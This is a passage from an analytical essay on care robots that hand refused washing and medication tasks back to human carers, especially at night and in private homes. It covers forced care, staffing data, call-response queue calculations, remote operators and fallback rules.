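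A home could prevent some of this by having workers keep a share of the calm tasks. If the workers in the example did one in five of them, this would take 35 hours a week, and the robots would still save 140 of the original 250 hours. Workers could also do all the washing for the few residents who refuse robots most often, which would make many of the calls unnecessary.

Doing only resisted tasks is also hard on the worker. For *District nurses’ experiences with involuntary treatment in dementia care at home*, Moermans, Hamers and colleagues (2023) interviewed 16 Belgian nurses about 34 cases of involuntary treatment, 24 of which included forced washing. The nurses had helped make the decision in 14 cases. They found these stressful, especially at first, but came to think the treatment was right. One said she knew in her head that it had to be done, "but in my heart, it hurts".

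In the other 20 cases somebody else had decided, usually the family. The nurses thought the treatment was wrong in 13 of these. They generally tried to negotiate, gave the treatment anyway when the family insisted, and found this hard to live with. A night worker whose manager wants every resident dry by four o'clock is in much the same position, because the robot hands the wash back to him but he doesn't really get to decide whether to do it.

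Many of the nurses became less distressed over time, but one said that colleagues with 30 years' service were more likely to use force and asked fewer questions about it. Moermans et al. suggest that long exposure may have desensitised them. A worker whose only job was washing people who resisted would get that exposure much faster.

### How robots could reduce force

The row in which the home keeps its staff is also the best argument for the robots. With 150 minutes, more than anyone needs to wash Mrs Ward, the worker could make her tea, sit with her and try again at four. The Norwegian nurses said they needed this sort of flexibility, but their lists didn't allow it.

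Handing a task back doesn't always lead to force, because some refusals can end when a human carer takes over. If Mrs Ward is refusing the robot and not the wash, she may let Amina wash her within minutes. This isn't a benefit compared with a home that has no robots, since the robot caused the refusal.

Using less force now may also mean less resistance later. A manager at one of the Canadian homes told Goodman and colleagues about a resident with profound dementia who had injured many staff. She believed staff had unintentionally made him more aggressive by holding him down. The home later banned forced care, mainly because workers were getting hurt. Some staff found it hard at first to walk away from someone who needed help, but came to value having time to go at the resident's pace. If a robot's pause spares Mrs Ward a struggle this week, she may resist less next week. But she may resist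 more if each pause ends with a worker holding her wrists.

### Robots, staffing and restraint in Japan

The best data on what happens when robots arrive come from Japanese nursing homes, which Lee, Iizuka and Eggleston surveyed in 2020 and 2022 for *Robots and Labor in Nursing Homes* (2024). Homes that adopted robots used fewer restraints and had fewer pressure ulcers, and their workers shifted towards what the researchers call "human touch" tasks. Pressure ulcers fell by 26%, according to ITIF's *Robot Adoption in Nursing Homes Is Positively Correlated With Productivity* (2024). In a summary for the Cato Institute, the researchers add that the improvements were associated especially with monitoring robots, and that robots that help residents move around were associated with more falls.

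This is encouraging, but it doesn't show that the robots caused the improvement. Homes that buy robots may be better run in other ways. The researchers controlled for management practices, but in a later paper they still describe the results as correlational.

*Robots and Labor in the Service Sector* (Eggleston, Iizuka and colleagues, 2026) has a better test of how robots affect staffing. It uses a 2017 survey of 857 homes and the number of robots that each prefecture planned to subsidise per home. A subsidy makes a home more likely to buy robots but should not otherwise affect its staffing, so if homes in prefectures with larger subsidy plans have more staff, the robots are a likely cause. By this method, adopting robots increased the number of care workers by 28% and of nurses by 39%, and made homes less likely to report trouble keeping staff.

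So these homes did not, on average, cut staff numbers in response to robots. However, the whole increase was in non-regular staff, who are often part-time. The survey did not record hours worked, so residents may have had more care, less, or the same amount from more people. Lee and colleagues' study also linked robots to less demand for experienced workers, according to The Robot Report. A part-time newcomer is less likely to know that Mrs Ward will let Amina wash her.

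A more basic problem is that the robots were of a different kind. The most common type in 2017 was a monitor that alerts staff when a resident has left her bed or fallen. Such a monitor could plausibly replace a restraint, because staff who know at once that a resident is up have less reason to confine her. But it doesn't wash anyone, so it can't hand a refused wash back to a carer. Only 2.9% of the homes had a robotic bathing aid. The Japanese results show that robot use and less restraint can occur together, but they don't test the sorting effect.

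Whether robots save time at all is also disputed. *Can 'Robots Won't Save Japan' Save Robotics?* (2024) reviews a book by the anthropologist James Wright, who studied a Japanese care home he calls Sakura. Wright found that handling and looking after the robots added to the care workers' labour. Staff had to move a lifting robot called Hug to each resident, and it was too big for some rooms and corridors. It also left fewer chances for the joking and gossip that usually go with a lift, calm moments when carers and residents get to know each other.

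Another Japanese team has reported the opposite. *Robotic Care Equipment Improves Communication between Care Recipient and Caregiver* reports that after long-term use of transfer equipment, caregivers talked more to the person they were lifting and both smiled more. This is a case study, and Wright's is effectively one too. Both could easily be right, since a machine that takes the weight frees the carer to talk only if it doesn't also need her full attention.

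Small amounts of extra work add up. Staff in studies reviewed by *Adoption of Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Robots in Long-Term Care Homes* complained about having to clean, charge and fix robots and teach residents to use them. If each of the robots' 700 tasks in the 800-task example requires five minutes of such work, staff would spend 58 hours a week on it, a third of the time the robots were supposed to save.

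### Measurements that would settle it

Researchers should compare how often workers use force before and after the robots arrive, both as a share of resisted tasks and as a share of all care tasks, because the first rate alone can hide an increase in force. Suppose that before the robots, residents resist 100 of 800 tasks and workers use force in 20. Afterwards residents resist 160, because some of them dislike the machine. In 80 of these tasks the resident relaxes when a familiar carer takes over, and in the other 80 the hurried workers use force 32 times. Workers use force in 20% of resisted tasks both before and after, but the number of forced tasks rises from 20 to 32.

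Several other measurements would help to tell the two accounts apart:

| What to measure | If the coercion only moves | If it shrinks |
|---|---|---|
| Forced tasks per 100 care tasks | Unchanged or higher | Lower |
| Refusals that end when a familiar carer takes over | Few | Many |
| Worker's time for each resisted task | Same or shorter | Longer |
| Resisted tasks per worker per shift | Higher | Same or lower |
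| Resistance by the same resident after some months | Same or higher | Lower |

Researchers would also have to record what happened when nobody used force. If forced washes become rarer while more residents lie wet and develop sores, neglect has replaced force. Researchers should check sedative prescriptions too, because a drugged resident resists less. The Canadian nurse whose patient kicks said she makes sure "he has his meds" before the three workers go in.

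The robots' logs would be a poor source for most of this. A robot can record Mrs Ward's push and its call for a worker, but once the worker takes over, the log may show only that staff completed the task. Asking the workers would not be much better, for the reason Backhouse and colleagues give. The most reliable method would be to have trained observers watch a sample of washes, with consent from the residents or from someone entitled to speak for them. This is intrusive. Workers may also be gentler while being watched, so the observers should compare their notes with records of bruises.

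Researchers could introduce the robots to one unit at a time, in random order, to separate their effect from other changes in the care home. They could also spend the same money on an extra night worker in some units. Comparing a home before and after the robots arrive shows only whether robots are better than the present staff shortage, and Mrs Ward might do better still with a second person on duty.

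## What happens at night or at home when nobody answers

When someone refuses a wash, handing the decision to a human carer only helps if a carer is available. At three in the morning, a care home may have one carer awake for a whole floor, and a private house may have none.

### How many people work at night

Mrs Ward's home is invented, but its one night worker for 30 residents is within the range that real homes report. The rural Swedish home in *Dignity in bodily care at the end of life* had two assistant nurses for 32 residents from 9 pm to 7 am. *Staffing Levels in Ohio's Nursing Homes, Assisted Livings, and Memory Care Units* (Nelson, Bowblis and colleagues, 2024) reports 10.4 residents per direct care worker in nursing homes during the day, and more at night.

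Some German night workers look after far more residents than Mrs Ward's. In autumn 2023 the German nurses' association (DBfK) surveyed 814 people about their last night shift in long-term care. According to its report, *Die Situation im Nachtdienst in der Langzeitpflege*, almost a fifth had been responsible for 80 or more residents, and most had worked alone or with a care assistant. One respondent pointed out that if there are two emergencies, you can only be at one of them. A survey like this may attract the nurses with most to complain about, but a university survey of 276 carers had found similar conditions eight years earlier. In *Pflege in Deutschland*, Mohr (2015) reports that they looked after an average of 52 residents each and that most had no backup service to call in a crisis.

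The person on duty may also lack the training to make some of the decisions the robot hands over. Only 26.9% of the German dementia units in *Typology of Dementia-Specific Care Units* always had a registered nurse on the night shift. An older British study, JRF's *Supporting older people in care homes at night*, found that night staff had less training and supervision than day staff, and could feel isolated and very anxious. A care assistant can decide to leave Mrs Ward until half past three, but may not know whether the red patch on her hip can wait that long.

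### Fewer night staff in homes with sensors

Japan's staffing rules allow some homes to have fewer people on at night if they install monitoring technology. This began in 2018, when the health ministry relaxed the requirement for a staffing bonus. Homes normally had to have one more night worker than the minimum, but those with monitors for at least 15% of residents needed only 0.9 of an extra worker.

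In 2021 the minimum itself came down. Under the amended national standard, certain nursing homes may run the night shift with 80% of the usual number of staff if they have a sensor for every resident and every night worker carries a communication device. At least one worker must always be present for up to 60 residents, and at least two for more than 60. In 2024 the ministry extended the idea to health facilities for older people, where the night minimum fell from 2 workers to 1.6. Since the ministry counts staff by the day, 1.6 presumably means two workers for part of the night and one for the rest. Over nine hours, the second worker could be absent for about three and a half. (Another 2024 exception covers total staffing and is not specific to nights. It lets some care homes that use several technologies go from 1 worker per three residents to 0.9.)

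The ministry's notice of March 2024 sets fairly strict conditions. The home must run a trial of at least three months at normal staffing, overseen by a committee that includes people who work nights. The committee has to check whether any part of the night has become too busy. The home may not abolish its rounds outright, and it needs staff on call who can arrive within about 30 minutes.

The law has allowed homes to use technology to justify fewer night staff. Most homes may not have used this permission, and the Japanese homes that adopted robots in the 2017 survey did not reduce their headcount on average. The sensors that justified the permission also save the night worker some rounds, whereas a washing robot that meets a refusal gives the worker an extra task. A manufacturer that asked for the same concession for washing robots would need to show that, when only one person is on duty,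 answering the robots' calls takes less time than the robots save by washing residents.

If a home miscalculates how many staff it needs, the first harm may be to residents' skin. *Nursing Home Staffing and Quality*, which uses surveys of more than 1,000 Japanese homes between 2020 and 2024, found fewer ulcers in homes with more staff per resident, but no link between staffing and the use of restraint. The ulcer finding is a correlation, so it does not prove that short staffing causes ulcers.

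Care England, the care providers' association, wants homes to replace hourly night checks with continuous monitoring. *Night-Time Care is Broken. Here's What Comes Next* says that some providers have cut physical night checks by up to 90%, and that this is "not about replacing staff". The association is promoting a study tour with Adaptive Care, so it is not neutral. Its concern about sleep is reasonable, though, because opening Mrs Ward's door every hour can wake and upset her, and JRF also found that indiscriminate checking disturbed residents. But if carers no longer look in, nobody will respond to a robot's missed call until somebody reads it.

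### How long residents wait after calling

Ali and Li (2020), in *Use of Notification and Communication Technology (Call Light Systems) in Nursing Homes*, timed 201 calls with a stopwatch in a 300-bed home in New York State. Staff took nine minutes on average to enter the resident's room, and some responses took as long as 20 minutes. Management expected staff to arrive within five minutes, but they took longer about half the time. The researchers timed calls around daytime meals, and they chose the home partly because families had complained about slow responses, so the figures may not hold for nights or for other homes.

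In about a tenth of the calls, the carer switched off the call light, asked the resident to wait and went back to somebody else. Around 3% of the time, the carer forgot to return. A robot could easily log all of these calls as answered. It should keep a call open until the responder decides, and show a reminder if he has only acknowledged it.

*Artificial Intelligence–Powered Digital Health Platform and Wearable Devices Improve Outcomes* reports response times for a commercial monitoring product in American assisted living. At the start of the study, staff took an average of 580 seconds to acknowledge an alert and 763.5 seconds, or nearly 13 minutes, to reach the resident. About three-quarters of the wait had therefore passed before anybody responded, and the walk to her room took the remaining three minutes. By the end of the study, the average time to reach the resident had fallen to 500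 seconds. The starting figures weaken one argument for letting the night worker decide by phone, because he would be saved the walk but Mrs Ward would still have to wait for him to look at the screen.

In *Perspectives of staff nurses*, nurses in four American hospitals reported a much shorter response time at night, 3.42 minutes. This was their estimate of their own speed, and it may not apply to care homes.

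A manager could try to shorten the wait by setting a target response time. ANMF (SA Branch) (2021), the South Australian branch of a nurses' union, complained that care homes were telling staff to answer bells within five to seven minutes, even during meal breaks, and disciplining those who failed. Such a target gives a night worker an incentive to tap the robot's message quickly without reading it.

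### A queue for Mrs Ward's night worker

Suppose the robots in Mrs Ward's home carry out 60 tasks in a nine-hour night and escalate 12 of them. Each call takes the worker 15 minutes on average. Calls arrive at random, and handling times vary randomly too (they follow an exponential distribution, so most are short and a few are very long). He deals with calls one at a time, in order. Queueing theory then gives the average wait before he starts on a call:

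average wait = *S* × *ρ* / (1 − *ρ*)

*S* is the average handling time, and *ρ* is the share of the carer's available time that calls take up. The fraction *ρ*/(1 − *ρ*) is the average number of calls ahead of a new one, counting the one the carer is dealing with. Each takes *S* minutes on average, so multiplying that number by *S* gives the average wait.

If he has no other duties, 12 calls take three of his nine hours, so *ρ* is 1/3. The average wait is 15 × (1/3)/(2/3), or 7.5 minutes, which is slightly shorter than the daytime wait at the New York home.

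But he also has other duties. If they take half his time, the simplest model is that each call now occupies him for 30 minutes. Then *ρ* is 2/3 and the average wait is 30 × 2 minutes, or an hour. The wait is eight times as long even though his workload from the robots hasn't changed.

If false alarms then double the calls to 24, answering them all would take 12 hours, but the night shift lasts only nine. The formula no longer applies, because *ρ* is above 1 and the queue grows throughout the shift. On average he can finish at most 18 calls, so at least six residents would still be waiting when the day staff arrived.

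| Who answers | Calls per night | Share of available time | Average wait |
|---|---|---|---|
| One worker with no other duties | 12 | 1/3 | 7.5 minutes |
| One worker with no other duties | 24 | 2/3 | 30 minutes |
| One worker, half his time taken | 8 | 4/9 | 24 minutes |
| One worker, half his time taken | 12 | 2/3 | 60 minutes |
| One worker, half his time taken | 24 | 4/3 | Grows all night |
| Two workers, half of each one's time taken | 12 | 1/3 | About 4 minutes |

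In the last row of the table, a second worker cuts the wait from an hour to under four minutes, because two people are rarely both busy when a call comes in. That is a much larger drop than the halving one might expect. It also makes Japan's 1.6 workers look less reassuring, since residents could go from the last row to the fourth during the hours when the second worker is away.

These are long-run averages. On a shift that starts with no backlog, the average wait would be under an hour, since a queue this busy takes many hours to build up to its long-run average. Doubling the handling time also only approximates real duties, which come in blocks. In a more detailed version, other jobs arrive at random, take 15 minutes each on average and fill half of the carer's time. If he always takes a robot's call before any other waiting job, the robots' calls wait about 19 minutes and the other jobs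 wait nearly two hours. Some of those jobs, such as folding laundry, can wait that long, but a resident who has rung her own bell cannot, so giving robots priority may just move the wait to people who asked for help themselves.

The queue also limits how sensitive the robot can be. In the earlier 800-task example, the detector's low threshold missed hardly any refusals but produced 308 calls. At that rate, 60 tasks would produce about 23 calls, which is more than this worker can handle. If the robot stopped at the low threshold but asked the resident before calling, there would be between 12 and 13 calls, with an average wait of about 70 minutes. That is still too long for someone who is cold and half undressed, but the queue would not grow all night.

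Doing fewer tasks at night would help more. *Sleep in Residential Aged Care* analyses evidence to an Australian Royal Commission, including reports that night staff woke residents at five in the morning to wash them so that the day shift had less to do. Robots would make this more tempting because they can wash people at any hour. If Mrs Ward's home moved a third of its night tasks to the daytime and the calls fell in proportion, the average wait would drop from an hour to 24 minutes. It would probably drop further, because people have one more reason to push a robot away when it wakes them.

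### Who could answer in a private home

Now suppose Mrs Ward still lives in her own house with her husband, and a robot washes her there. The robot could call several people, who differ a good deal in what they can do for her.

| Responder | How soon | What they can see | What they can do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sleeping husband | Minutes, if the call wakes him | Everything in the room | Reassure her and perhaps wash her, but he may be too frail to lift |
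| Daughter in another town | Unpredictable at night | The message, and a camera picture if Mrs Ward allows it | Talk to her, advise the robot, ring a neighbour |
| Telecare centre | Usually soon, since staff are awake to take calls | Usually nothing, but they can hear her | Talk to her and send somebody |
| Mobile response team | Perhaps half an hour, longer in the country | Everything in the room | Wash, change and lift her |
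| Remote operator driving the robot | Soon, if one is on shift | Whatever the cameras show | Only what the robot's arms can do |

Few published times exist for any of these, and the half-hour for a mobile team is based on the 30 minutes that Japan expects of on-call staff in care homes. A team that covers a whole district will often be slower. It will also have its own queue, and the same calculation applies to it as to the night worker's queue.

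When someone refuses a robot's help at night, the robot could wake their spouse, but that defeats much of the purpose of having it. The spouse may also be unable to help much. ABC News' *A robot is helping an ailing couple stay in their home* (2026) describes a wheeled robot that a university laboratory is trying out in Brenda and Brian Marquis's flat in New Hampshire. It asks Brian, who has dementia, whether he wants to exercise, and reminds him to eat and drink. It does not wash or lift him. If it did, and he pushed it away at night, it would have to wake Brenda, who uses a motorised wheelchair and looked for a robot because the couple could not find enough home carers.

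A spouse who has to handle a refusal alone may also be the person most tempted to force the care, like the two daughters in Backhouse and colleagues' interviews. A robot that calls a husband at three in the morning, every second night, seems likely to put him under the same pressure.

The daughter knows her mother, which no telecare worker does. She may know that the word "bath" causes trouble and "freshen up" doesn't. But in England, being the daughter gives her no general power to decide for another adult. If Mrs Ward has appointed her as an attorney for health and welfare, she can make many decisions about care once her mother lacks the capacity to make them. Even then, the Mental Capacity Act restricts an attorney's power to authorise restraint.

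For everyone else on the list, as for the night worker, the Act's protection depends on a reasonable belief about Mrs Ward's capacity and best interests. Her husband and the mobile team can see her and talk to her before forming that belief. A telecare worker who hears crying through a loudspeaker can reasonably decide to send help, but would struggle to justify telling the robot to hold her. The telecare centre is therefore mainly useful for finding somebody else, and the robot should send it a request for a visit rather than for permission.

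### Remote operators in the bathroom

A remote operator takes over both the decision and the movements, so this is a task return, even though the operator never enters the house. It suits a robot company well because one operator can serve many homes without travelling.

Home robots already rely on people in this way for housework. When 1X opened orders for its humanoid NEO in October 2025, it offered remote staff who could guide the robot through chores it had not learned. The company said that operators would need the owner's permission, and that owners could have people blurred in the video and put parts of the home off limits. Most other home robots avoid the problem by doing less. The Marquises' robot runs on prompts and yes-or-no answers, so an operator would have little to take over. Robots are starting to provide physical care in homes, though. The Korea Daily's *Care Robots* (2026)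 mentions a Cornell University study in which a feeding robot spent a month in somebody's home.

Blurring the operator's view works when the robot is emptying a dishwasher, but during a wash it hides what the operator most needs to see, such as whether Mrs Ward is wincing or whether the skin on her hip has broken. If the company turns the blurring off, a stranger watches a naked woman who has just refused to be washed. Making the bathroom off limits would prevent this, but the operator then couldn't help with the task the robot is most likely to call about.

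Permission is also a problem, because the "owner" who agrees to let an operator in may be the daughter who pays for the robot, while the operator sees Mrs Ward's body. Mrs Ward can't see who is watching, and if she has dementia she may not understand that anyone is. By refusing the wash, she has not agreed to let another person watch her. Some older people dislike the idea of a robot touching them even when nobody is watching. In a September 2026 survey of 104 people aged 65 or over in South Korea, reported by The Korea Daily, 31.7% worried about robots touching their bodies and 29.8% worried that fewer people would come to see them.

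A less intrusive arrangement would give the operator the robot's written message and a voice link, with the cameras off. The robot would tell the woman that a person called Tom was on the line, and Tom would ask her what was wrong. He could have the robot back away, bring a blanket or ring for a visit. If he needed to look, he would ask her first. If she could not answer, he would leave the camera off unless he had reason to think she was in danger. The company should also keep any pictures of her out of the data it uses to train robots.

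This restricts the operator to talking and to movements that she accepts, which is probably right for other reasons too. He cannot feel her push unless the controls transmit force, and remote control was too slow to lift AIREC's mannequin reliably. If the internet connection failed, nobody would be controlling the robot, so it must be able to let go and back off by itself.

### Ranking the fallbacks

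If none of these people answers, the robot could withdraw and try again later, make her comfortable, call someone else, call the emergency services or go on with the task. No single order suits every refusal, because delaying a wash has very different consequences from delaying an injection. The table gives a suggested order for each of three cases.

| Fallback | Refused wash | Soiled bed, skin breaking down | Refused vital medicine |
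|---|---|---|---|
| Make her comfortable, if she accepts it | First | First, while calling | Little use |
| Withdraw and retry | Second | Third | Second, while calling |
| Call someone else | Third, without urgency | Second, at once | First, someone with clinical training |
| Call emergency services | No | Only if nobody else can come in time | Before serious harm is due, or if she seems ill |
| Go on against her refusal | No | No | No |

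In the ordinary case, a woman refuses a wash and no carer answers the robot's call. The robot makes her comfortable, moves away, and asks again when she is awake, but it should not wake her to ask. After two or three refusals, it should leave the wash until morning. Calling an ambulance for a damp nightdress would frighten her and take a crew away from somebody who needed it.

The soiled bed is harder, because waiting until morning could do lasting damage. A nurse should have set a deadline in the care plan, for example two hours. In the long-run version of the queue with an hour's average wait, about one call in six waits more than two hours, so the robot can't rely on the night worker alone. If he doesn't answer, it should immediately ring the next person, preferably a nurse or a mobile team rather than an ambulance. An ambulance crew may be slow to reach a case that isn't life-threatening,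 and may take her to hospital when she only needed clean sheets. If the deadline is close and nobody else can come, the robot should still call an ambulance, because an unnecessary journey is better than an open wound.

A human carer might well be justified in cleaning her against her protests if he had tried everything else and the harm was serious enough. The robot has a weaker case. Damaged skin tears easily when someone twists away from a grip, so force is most dangerous when there is the strongest reason to use it. The carer might also find that she lets him clean her if she lies on her other side.

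When a patient refuses a vital medicine, the robot should first find out whether the refusal is a sign that the dose could harm them. Mrs Ward may be refusing insulin because she has already had it, or because she feels sick and has not eaten, and the injection could then harm her. A nurse or an out-of-hours doctor can work this out from her records and a blood sugar reading. Meanwhile, the robot can keep offering the dose unless they tell it to stop. How long it can wait before calling an ambulance depends on the medicine, and someone with clinical training has to enter that time beforehand, much as the overseer did for EthEl.

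Townsend and colleagues' hypothetical robot would give urgent insulin even if the patient refused it. That rule is easiest to defend on the rare night when the dose is vital, the patient can't understand what she is refusing, and snow has closed the roads. Giving the dose then might save her life. But the rule also applies whenever the robot wrongly believes it is in that position. Suppose that one refused dose in 100 is such an emergency, and that the robot classifies 95% of refusals correctly. Out of 1,000 refused doses, it would rightly force nine or ten and wrongly force about 50. A designer could accept five wrongful injections for each life saved, but an unneeded dose of insulin can also kill.

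If Mrs Ward understands what she is refusing, her refusal of the medicine stands, even if she may die as a result. The robot should still call, so that somebody can check that she understands and offer her another treatment.

### Instructions agreed in advance

Many of these calls would be unnecessary if the robot already had a record of what Mrs Ward wanted. She could decide much of this on a good day, with her daughter and a nurse. She might say that she would rather sleep in a damp nightdress than be woken, that Amina should be called first, and that nobody should ring her daughter before seven unless Mrs Ward is in danger.

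Instructions like these shorten the queue. If they settled half of the 12 calls, the night worker who has half his time free would have six left to answer, and the average wait would fall from an hour to 15 minutes. The instructions also raise few moral problems, because they tell the robot how to leave her alone or whom to call.

An instruction to override her refusal is a different case. Suppose she wrote five years ago, "If I ever fight you over washing, wash me anyway. I couldn't bear to smell." This is sometimes called a Ulysses instruction, after the hero who had his crew tie him to the mast and ignore his pleas. The philosopher Ronald Dworkin argued that such wishes should govern the care of someone with dementia, because they express a view of her whole life that she can no longer form. The legal scholar Rebecca Dresser objected that the person who now has to live with the care may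 have different interests, and that her present fear and pleasure count.

Dresser's objection is strong when it comes to washing. The woman who wrote the instruction imagined the shame of being dirty, but probably not waking in the dark with a machine holding her arm. She may not have known that such machines would exist. Dworkin's view is stronger when the earlier wish concerns something that mattered to her all her life and the present distress is slight and brief.

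Under English law, she can make a binding advance refusal of a medical treatment. According to the Mental Capacity Act's code of practice, she cannot in advance refuse basic care such as being kept clean, although carers must still take her wishes about it into account. An earlier request that carers use force is not binding either. Whoever had to decide that night could treat it only as evidence of her best interests.

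An instruction to override her can inform a person who comes to the room, but it should not authorise the robot to proceed alone. It also needs a date and a review. "Leave me until morning" was sensible when she wrote it in March, but not after the sore appeared in June.

### A rule against tasks that nobody can take back

Some critics would not let a robot begin any task unless a responder is available to take it back. This rule is attractive because it prevents situations where every fallback is bad. It also makes the home deal with a staff shortage it created, since it must either pay somebody to be available or leave the robot idle.

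Read strictly, the rule would leave the robot idle for most of the night. If each of the 60 tasks takes 15 minutes and the worker has to stand by for each one separately, he needs 15 hours. If he is free for half of a nine-hour night, he can stand by for only 18 tasks. He could cover more if several robots worked at once, but they might call him at the same time. If three robots each have a one-in-five chance of calling, two or more will call about 10% of the time.

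A more humane objection is that people like the Marquises may get no help at all if they can't have a robot without backup. In the Korean survey, 30.8% of the older people wanted technology to help them get to the toilet at night, and many would presumably rather risk getting stuck halfway than lie in a wet bed. An adult who understands that risk is entitled to take it. She can also tell the robot when to stop and when to start again, so she needs a responder mainly for accidents.

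The rule makes more sense when it applies to steps instead of whole tasks. Before each step, the robot would check that it could either end the step alone, leaving the person safe, covered and reasonably comfortable, or get a human there before the wait caused serious harm. Reminding Mrs Ward to drink easily passes this check. So does washing her face and hands, since the robot can stop at any moment. Taking off her nightdress passes only if someone can come quickly, or if the robot uncovers one arm at a time and keeps a blanket over the rest of her. Lifting her out of bed fails unless someone is in the building, because a robot that breaks down halfway cannot put her back.

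Under this version, a robot could do a fair amount at night but much less in an empty house. It would be most restricted in helping people with dementia who live alone, who can neither judge the risk nor free themselves from the robot. This would be a real loss to them, and their families will say so. But if nobody can reach a person who cannot get away from the robot, arranging for someone to visit her should come before giving her a stronger robot.

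Regulators could enforce the rule the way Japan enforces its conditions for night staffing. A home that wanted robots to undress or lift people after dark would first run them for three months with its normal number of staff, and record how long each resident who refused waited for a human. If residents waited longer than their care plans allowed, the home would have to limit the robots to chores such as folding towels at night.
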